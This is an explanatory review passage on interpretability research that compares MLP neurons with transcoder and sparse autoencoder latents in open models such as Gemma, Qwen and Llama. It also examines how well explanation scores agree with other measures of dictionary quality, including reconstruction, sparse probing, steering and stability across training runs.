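A gated MLP, the kind in current open models, computes two weighted sums of the input $x$ for each neuron, $g = w_g \cdot x$ and $u = w_u \cdot x$. The neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Nearly all strong activations have a large positive $g$, so

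$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big]$$

The activation is strongly positive when $g+u$ is large, meaning the input points along $w_g + w_u$, and strongly negative when $g-u$ is large, meaning the input points along $w_g - w_u$. If the two weight vectors have similar lengths, these directions are nearly perpendicular, so the neuron's positive and negative activations detect different input directions. Both add the same output vector, but with opposite signs.

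Shabalin and Piotrowski then keep the k most active of these half-neurons on each token, with k set to 32, 64 or 128. They select by number in each layer because a fixed activation cut-off would treat layers differently. In the Qwen 3 models, the activation needed to reach the top k grows about tenfold from early to late layers.

### Latents that copy neurons

An MLP reduced to its top neurons has the same form as a transcoder, so their weights can be compared directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same half-neuron. Random directions in Gemma 3 4B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

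They looked for neuron features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These are some of the results two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Latents in the layer | Neuron features among latents | Neuron features among activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
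| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features are a minority of latents but usually account for more than half of all activations. In Gemma 3 4B, the average neuron feature fires about 18 times as often as the average other latent, or more than 11 times as often excluding dead latents. Neuron features' share of activations is close to zero in early layers and passes 50% around the middle of the model.

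About 9% of the latents in the Gemma 3 4B transcoder are neuron features, so the average explanation score of a random sample mostly reflects the other 91%. But most of the latents active on a particular token are neuron features. Their directions are nearly the same as those of neurons, so any advantage over neurons has to come largely from firing less often.

The share of activations that neuron features account for depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. In the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share was only 13% to 25%, compared with 64% in Google's transcoder. They used a threshold of 0.7 for their own transcoders, which lowers the count a little, but the difference is still large.

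Further tests suggest that neuron features are the more dependable part of a transcoder. Two transcoders with 32,000 latents that differed only in their random starting weights shared 9,800 latents, including 7,600 neuron features. Two with a million latents shared 22,000, including 10,500 neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times wider therefore only about doubled the number of latents that training found reliably, to roughly the number of half-neurons in the layer (20,480).

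A Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On layer 22, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while the remaining latents gave about 0.05.

This doesn't mean that all the other latents are artefacts. Just over half of the shared latents in the widest pair were not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski report many such latents in a second set of transcoders, which they haven't analysed. The Jacobian also measures only the effect of very small changes in the input.

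In one reported case, a transcoder improves on single neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, none of them specific to red. Some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons and respond much more specifically to the colour.

### Reconstructing a layer or replacing it

A set of units can be easy to describe and still leave out much of what the layer does. Two measures of what is left out give different answers for neurons. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the layer's true output $y$ with the output $\hat{y}$ rebuilt from the sparse units:

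$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average output. An FVU above 1 is worse than always predicting the average. The second measure puts $\hat{y}$ into the model in place of $y$ and uses the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between probability distributions, to find how far the model's next-token predictions move.

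In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared neurons with learned latents on an 18-layer model, setting every neuron below a threshold to zero. Stronger neuron activations were increasingly interpretable, and above some threshold neurons roughly matched learned latents on automated tests. But thresholded neurons were worse than learned dictionaries at both reconstructing the model's layers and replacing them. The largest cross-layer transcoder, a type of learned dictionary, matched the original model's most likely next token on half of the test prompts.

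Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same on Gemma 3 4B, where the top neurons had an FVU above 1. They then added a small correction, a trained linear map applied to the output of the remaining neurons:

$$\hat{y}' = W\hat{y} + b$$

With this map, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders across the models they tested. The FVU stayed well above the transcoders'. Extra terms, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, lowered the FVU but didn't improve the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn helps to reconstruct the layer without affecting the model's behaviour.

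This time the comparison slightly favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence but evaluated the transcoders as released. A transcoder with the same correction might improve too. But the map for Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million weights per layer, against about 1.3 billion for the transcoder, so neurons needed very little extra training to compete.

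The ranking also depends on the transcoder. Anthropic's replacement score measures how much of a prediction an attribution graph (a map of the units' effects on each other) traces to interpretable units. With 10 to 100 units active per token, Google's transcoders scored higher than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

### Labelled concepts and pairs of words

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested neurons and latents on 113 sparse probing tasks, including sentiment, language, toxicity and computer code. For each task, they ranked units by how differently they activate on positive and negative examples, then trained a classifier on the top-ranked ones.

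With a single unit, neurons had a higher mean AUROC than transcoder latents on all eight models compared. The gap ranged from 0.011 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 on Gemma 2 2B. In a separate count for Llama, the best neuron did better on 79 tasks, the best latent did better on 15, and the rest were nearly tied.

The main text describes these as thresholded neurons, but the results table labels them dense, and the method in the appendix includes no thresholding. Ye and colleagues found that thresholding made neurons perform worse on sparse probing, so the version that performs best here is probably not the one that does well on interpretability tests.

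The dictionaries won mainly on tasks about specific word pairs (bigrams), so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test of these. They took 1,500 pairs such as "social security" from a billion tokens of web text. The test set for each pair had 1,600 passages containing the pair and 1,600 containing only one of its words, so a unit that recognised just "security" would do badly.

In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had a mean AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89, and the best single transcoder latent between 0.96 and 0.99. With eight units, neurons reached at least 0.98. However, a unit can have a high AUROC without being devoted to the pair. For 75.6% of pairs, the passage that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent contained the pair, compared with 0.0% for neurons.

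A score of 0% means that nobody reading a neuron's top examples would learn that it responds to one of these pairs. A neuron can still respond to "social security" along with many other things that activate it more strongly.

Width probably explains part of this. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 11,614 pairs that were common enough for the test, some appearing only three times in a million tokens. A layer with 20,480 half-neurons has little room for that many dedicated units, while a dictionary of 262,000 latents has plenty. Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, has many extra groups of neurons and uses only a few of them on each token. The neurons in those groups matched 20.1% of pairs.

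How a transcoder is trained also matters. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched 21.7% of pairs and a plain TopK transcoder only 2.6%, although their AUROC scores were similar. The 75.6% therefore applies only to one transcoder family on one model, and some transcoders hardly do better than neurons.

### Neurons trained to be sparse

Thresholding makes neurons sparse after training, so it can't change what each one learned to respond to. Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders on a sparse transformer, whose neurons become sparse during training. That model can therefore also be used to test whether sparsity itself makes neurons easier to describe.

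For the explanation scores, GPT-4o mini described 100 random neurons from each model, then classified 20 new passages for each neuron, half of which activated it.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Explanation score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
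| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The two dense models with 1,024 and 8,192 neurons differ only in width, and the wider one scored 0.06 higher. Limiting activity at the larger width raised the score by another 0.20. Width alone therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total gain, and sparsity for most of the rest.

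Some of the 0.20 gain could come from the test. A neuron in the sparse model fires on about one token in 1,000 on average, and passages that don't activate such a rare unit are easy to reject. Thresholding the dense model's neurons so that only eight stay active per token, then scoring them again, would show how much of the gain comes from rare firing and how much from neurons learning to specialise. The study compares the sparse model only with dense models that have no limit on active neurons.

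A second experiment gives more direct evidence of specialisation. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one sparse layer. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons. One mixed sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. Because the sparse layer's units were known in advance, this shows polysemantic neurons appearing when a smaller, denser layer is trained to reproduce a larger, sparse one.

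The price in accuracy was small in this setting. Across 35 models, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ fitted

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP as a multiple of the residual stream and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Going from 64 active neurons to eight raises the predicted loss by about 3%, which making the layer 2.3 times wider would recover. But these are five-layer models that write children's stories, and the formula may not hold for models with much more to represent.

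### Why the studies disagree

The clearest disagreement is between two studies of thresholded neurons. Paulo and colleagues found them much less interpretable than latents, even after keeping only the 32 most active neurons per token, while Ye and colleagues found the two nearly equal.

| Study | Neurons | Dictionary | Activating text used in the test | Latents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Top 32 | Residual-stream SAE, 131,000 latents | All ten deciles | 0.14 (fuzzing) |
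| Paulo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Top 32 | Residual-stream SAE | All ten deciles | 0.26 (fuzzing) |
| Ye and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Top 10 | MLP-output SAE, 16,000 latents | 4 of 14 passages in SAEBench's test | 0.01 |
| Ye and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Top 10 | MLP-output SAE, 32,000 latents | 4 of 14 passages in SAEBench's test | 0.01 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Gemma 3 4B | Top k, split by sign | Transcoder | Strongest activations | About level (sort evaluation) |
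| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Gemma 3 4B | Top k, split by sign | Transcoder | Whole range | Noticeable (sort evaluation) |

SAEBench's scores cover a narrower range than those of Paulo and colleagues, so the gap between neurons and SAE latents will look smaller there. Rescaling the scores helps to check whether this explains the difference between the two studies. In SAEBench's results for Gemma 2 2B, thresholded neurons covered 90% of the distance from an untrained MLP's score to the SAE's. In the results of Paulo and colleagues, neurons covered a third of the distance from a random SAE's score to the trained SAE's in Gemma 2 9B, and none of it in Llama. The two baselines aren't equivalent, but the narrower range is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

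The choice of dictionary explains some of the difference. Paulo and colleagues used wider SAEs and mostly the residual stream. In their results, a wider SAE gained about 0.03 on fuzzing in Gemma, and using the residual stream gained about 0.02 in Llama. Together, these gains are around a third of Gemma's 0.14.

On this evidence, making neurons sparser raises their scores only slightly. Keeping 10 of Gemma 2 2B's 9,216 neurons makes each one fire about half as often as keeping 32 of Llama's 14,336. When Paulo and colleagues cut the number of neurons kept eightfold, from 256 to 32, fuzzing scores rose by only 0.03 in Gemma and 0.01 in Llama, so a further halving would probably add about 0.01.

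The part of the activation range that a test covers is a stronger candidate for explaining why results differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same neurons, latents and judge in both of their comparisons, and latents tied with neurons on the strongest activations but clearly led over the whole range. Paulo and colleagues drew activating snippets equally from every decile. Ye and colleagues' manual test used only the ten strongest texts, and SAEBench's automated test has few activating passages for each unit.

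The treatment of negative activations may matter most for Llama. Ye and colleagues count a neuron as active only when its value is positive, which ignores its negative activations but gives the explainer only one side to describe. If Paulo and colleagues ranked neurons by absolute value, each description had to cover two unrelated patterns, one for positive activations and one for negative. This would help explain why Llama's neurons scored near chance in their test but well above chance in Transluce's survey, which described the two sides separately.

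Anthropic's result and the one on Gemma 3 4B are easier to reconcile. Both studies found that keeping only the neurons above a threshold gives a poor replacement for the MLP, but only Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a correction. Anthropic also compared neurons with cross-layer transcoders, which can write to every later layer. If it applied one threshold to all layers, it may have kept too many neurons in some and too few in others.

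## Whether explanation scores agree with other measures of dictionary quality

How neurons compare with dictionaries depends on the measure. On SAEBench, for example, thresholded neurons nearly matched SAE latents on explanation scores but did much worse at removing spurious correlations. Rankings among dictionaries can also change with the measure. Studies that score many dictionaries on several measures find that explanation scores correlate only weakly with some measures and negatively with others, so researchers can't use them as a general measure of quality.

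### The other measures

Explained variance measures how much of a layer's activations a dictionary reconstructs, and loss recovered measures how much the missing part matters to the model. Researchers run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations. They compare its prediction loss, $H^*$, with the loss of the intact model, $H_{\text{orig}}$, and the loss when zeros replace the activations, $H_0$:

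$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Sparse probing trains a classifier to predict a labelled concept, such as a text's language, from the one, two or five latents that best distinguish it.

Two tests of concept isolation set latents to zero. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns from biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it picks up gender as well as profession. Researchers zero the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and check how well the classifier then predicts profession on balanced text:

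$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74, and a classifier trained on profession alone reaches 0.95, the score is 0.4. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents for one class, such as dentists. Its score is the dentist classifier's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other professions' classifiers.

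The causal editing test swaps latent values between two inputs to change an attribute such as a country's continent. Its score averages how well the swap changes that attribute and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

Zeroing latents is a stricter test of isolation than editing them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that editing a few key latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, but zeroing removes a concept completely only if the researchers have found all of its latents.

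### SAEBench across more than 200 dictionaries

SAEBench scores more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Explanation scores tend to rise as dictionaries get wider or sparser. Greater width also raises loss recovered but worsens absorption and SCR in most designs. Greater sparsity (lower L0) usually worsens reconstruction, causal editing and TPP. Sparse probing and SCR sometimes peak at a moderate L0.

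Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the conflict over width. They also considered a simpler explanation for the SCR results, that zeroing 20 latents alters a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. This can't be the whole reason, because most designs still scored worse with width when the researchers zeroed anywhere from 5 to 500 latents.

The designs also rank differently on different measures. At L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven on loss recovered, although they led on most other measures. The p-anneal SAEs came sixth on loss recovered but were among the easiest to describe.

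Explanation scores can also miss improvements that other measures are meant to detect. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty designed to reduce splitting and absorption. The penalty did not significantly change explanation scores on 128 latents per SAE, though a sample that small could miss a difference of 0.03. The result does fit the earlier calculation that absorption barely lowers detection scores.

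A check on Pythia-1B suggests that sparse probing and SCR depend more on what a model has learned than explanation scores do. SAEs fitted to the untrained model had only slightly lower explanation scores than SAEs fitted to the trained model, but they did much worse on sparse probing and SCR.

Sparse probing is also a limited measure of usefulness. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, every SAE clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a classifier restricted to the same number of residual-stream coordinates, but in practice a classifier can use all the coordinates. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, an ICML 2025 paper, compared SAE-based classifiers with strong ordinary ones when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were noisy, or test data differed from the training data. The SAE-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve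 the results.

### What a correlation across dictionaries shows

A correlation between two measures depends heavily on which dictionaries are in the collection. As an illustration, suppose that doubling the width raises both the explanation score and loss recovered by one unit. Suppose also that doubling L0 lowers the explanation score by one unit and raises loss recovered by one. If $w$ is the logarithm of the width to base 2, and $s$ that of L0, then up to a constant the explanation score is $w - s$ and loss recovered is $w + s$. When width and L0 vary independently, the correlation between the two measures is

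$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w) - \mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(w) + \mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

| Dictionaries compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One width, six L0 values from 20 to 640 | −1 |
| Widths of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, same L0 values | −0.04 |
| The same, plus widths of 262,000 and one million | 0.47 |

The relationship between the measures is identical in all three rows, and only the mix of dictionaries changes. A correlation near zero can therefore come from two strong relationships that cancel out.

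The arithmetic may help explain why *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a reanalysis of SAEBench, found a rank correlation of −0.66 between monosemanticity and completeness, which reflects how faithfully an SAE reconstructs the activations. Among SAEs with about 4,000 latents, the correlation was −0.88. A small dictionary has to give up some reconstruction accuracy to keep its latents easy to interpret. Pooling several widths probably weakens the correlation because extra width improves both reconstruction and interpretability.

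Measures of SAE quality also agree only loosely in vision models, where *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that most pairs of reconstruction and interpretability measures were at most moderately correlated.

A correlation across dictionaries is also weak evidence about latents within one dictionary. Well-described latents could steer better than others in the same dictionary even if dictionaries with higher average explanation scores steered no better than other dictionaries, and the reverse is also possible.

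### Explanation scores and steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares explanation scores with steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. The researchers trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. They measured explanation scores with SAEBench's test.

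For steering they used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. The researchers steered with 100 latents from each SAE, chose the strength of the push on five instructions and tested it on five others.

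They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of dictionary pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Over all 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means the dictionary with the higher explanation score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

L0 probably accounts for part of this agreement. When the researchers compared only dictionaries with similar L0, the average $\tau$ fell to 0.17, and its interval included zero. Agreement was strongest in sparse dictionaries, with a $\tau$ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and had disappeared by an L0 of about 520. Each group has only 15 SAEs, so the individual values are uncertain.

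Noise in the steering scores could also make the agreement look weaker than it is. Average scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. A text with no zero rating scores at least 1, so at most 17% of steered texts avoided a zero. With about 500 test texts per SAE, each steering score usually depends on fewer than a hundred such texts.

The researchers then tried to pick out the latents that steer well. They amplified each latent and measured how this changed the model's confidence in its $k$ likeliest next tokens:

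$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{amplified}}) - C_k(p_{\text{normal}}), \qquad C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

They ranked latents by the size of this change, in either direction, and for each SAE kept the high-ranking subset that steered best. Average steering scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40, but choosing subsets by their steering results probably inflates these scores a little.

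After selection, $\tau$ was −0.07 (interval −0.20 to 0.07). The paper's abstract presents this as the link between interpretability and utility vanishing among the best steering latents. But the comparison used the percentage gain in steering score from selection, not the score after it. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100%, compared with 200% for the first. If the second also has the higher explanation score, then explanation scores rank the two SAEs in the same order as steering scores, before and after selection, but in the opposite order from the gains.

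The explanation scores in this comparison also describe the whole dictionary, not the selected latents. So the result shows that an SAE's explanation score doesn't predict how much the SAE will benefit from selecting latents. It remains open whether well-described latents steer better than badly described ones.

### Steering with labelled latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report much better steering from SAE latents that they selected and labelled with supervision. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in a post on which it fires. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting the tag, and compared these predictions with the real tags using a calibrated F1 score:

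$$\mathrm{F1}^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{\pi\,(1 - \pi_0)}{\pi_0\,(1 - \pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. With $\pi_0$ set to 0.001, the factor $c$ adjusts the score as if each tag appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false positive counts about ten times, so a latent that fires on 80 of 100 tagged posts and on ten untagged posts has an ordinary F1 of 0.84 but a calibrated F1 of 0.57.

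In one steering test, researchers dropped rare tags and any latents that had little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags. On Gemma 2 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs of 131,000 latents, steering with the selected latents worked about as well on several forums as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small weight matrices to the model. Prompting the model to include the topic still worked better.

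Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. A latent that fired reliably on one topic and rarely elsewhere could therefore usually also push the model towards that topic. This is better evidence for a link between interpretability and steering than the pooled $\tau$ of 0.298, but the method differs from an explanation score in important ways. It tests how much of a topic the latent covers, which detection tests can't measure, and it penalises false positives heavily.

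The two steering studies don't really conflict, because a dictionary can contain 50 latents that steer well even if its latents steer poorly on average. Some of the improvement may also come from differences in the test. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas the original AxBench evaluation used one strength for all. They also used simple, popular topics as labels, and prompting improved with those labels too. But even with the original Neuronpedia labels, latents chosen by their method steered better than random ones, so selection also helped.

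### Latents that recur across training runs

People might also expect a good dictionary to be stable, since a second training run should find the same latents if they reflect something in the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

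Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

In nine SAE training runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight runs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all of them. The latents therefore fall roughly into those that recur across runs and those that depend on the starting weights.

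Paulo and Belrose scored the latents of two SAEs by detection, and the average was 0.72. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. For example, one latent described as responding to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations scored 0.87. Its counterpart in the other SAE, which had a similarity of 0.10 to it, was described as responding to characters inside larger words and scored 0.56. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the point, so it isn't typical.

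A good description is weak evidence that a latent belongs to a fixed set of units that the model uses. A single run also misses some interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a layer's activations, but not a complete list of what the model represents.

Stability and explanation scores agree on some training choices and disagree on others. Wider dictionaries had a smaller share of latents in common, although they get higher explanation scores. Dictionaries with fewer active latents per token had more in common, and they also get higher explanation scores. ReLU and Gated SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, but Gated and TopK SAEs get nearly the same explanation scores.

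### Measures without written descriptions

If explanation scores mostly reflected the explainer's skill, they should agree poorly with tests that don't use descriptions. Paulo and Belrose compared them with their intruder test and with the small embedding model that they tried in place of a judge. These are the correlations over 56 latents in SmolLM2-135M:

| Explanation score | Intruder test, human judge | Intruder test, language-model judge | Embedding test |
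|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (F1) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Detection (F1) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

With 56 latents, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.67, so the table can't rank the methods precisely. Fuzzing may agree better with the intruder test because both show the judge which tokens are marked. Each latent had only 10 to 20 human trials, so the human scores are noisy, which lowers every correlation with them. Explanation scores therefore measure something that people can recognise without a description, but a latent's score on one test only roughly predicts its score on another.

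*CE-Bench* removes the language-model judge as well. It uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories written by GPT-4.1, such as one about an immensely capable computer and one about a device that can't compute anything. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the latents' average activations on the two stories, and $\bar{I}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs, the benchmark computes

$$\max |V_1 - V_2| + \max |V_1 + V_2 - \bar{I}| - \alpha S$$

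after rescaling the differences. The first term rewards latents that distinguish the stories, the second rewards latents that respond unusually strongly or weakly to the subject, and $S$ penalises SAEs with many active latents.

Over 48 SAEs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's explanation scores, and the two ranked 77% of pairs in the same order. However, the researchers chose $\alpha = 0.25$ to maximise this agreement on the same SAEs. The score without the sparsity term gives a fairer estimate, with a correlation of 0.55 and 70% of pairs in the same order. That 70% is only slightly above the 65% of pairs on which explanation scores and steering agree.

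*CE-Bench* also takes the maximum over latents, so only the most responsive latent in each term affects the result. An SAE with a few sharp latents and thousands of meaningless ones could score well, whereas an explanation score averages over a random sample of latents. *CE-Bench* is therefore closer to a test of whether a dictionary has any latent that responds to a subject.

### Why a layer can stay unexplained when its latents score well

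A dictionary splits each activation vector into the part that its latents represent and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x = \sum_i h_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Explanation scores measure how well descriptions predict when each $h_i$ is active. They don't depend on the size of $\varepsilon$, and they give a latent that contributes almost nothing the same weight as one that contributes a great deal. Thresholded neurons could therefore score nearly as well as SAE latents while explaining little of the variance in their layer.

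Karvonen and colleagues used principal component analysis as a baseline. It reconstructs activations perfectly because nearly all of its components are active on every token, but its explanation scores were well below those of the Gemma Scope SAEs. MLP neurons also scored well below the SAEs.

Loss recovered can also make a dictionary look more complete than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, rises to 12.0 when a layer is replaced with zeros, and rises to 3.3 when the layer is replaced with the dictionary's reconstruction. Loss recovered is then 97%, although the model's loss is 10% higher with the reconstruction. Zeroing a whole layer of the residual stream raises the loss so much that most reconstructions score well by comparison.

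Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error could leave the layer poorly explained, because small mistakes in the descriptions add up. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token, and each description wrongly fits one token in a thousand. For each latent, about 3% of the 32-token snippets where it is inactive would contain a false match, which would lower its detection score by only 0.016. But someone who used the descriptions to predict which latents are active would get about 33 false activations on every token, roughly as many as the real ones.

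A direct test is to replace the latents' true activations with those a language model predicts from their descriptions, then measure how well the network still performs. Paulo and Belrose tried this in separate work and got mostly negative results.
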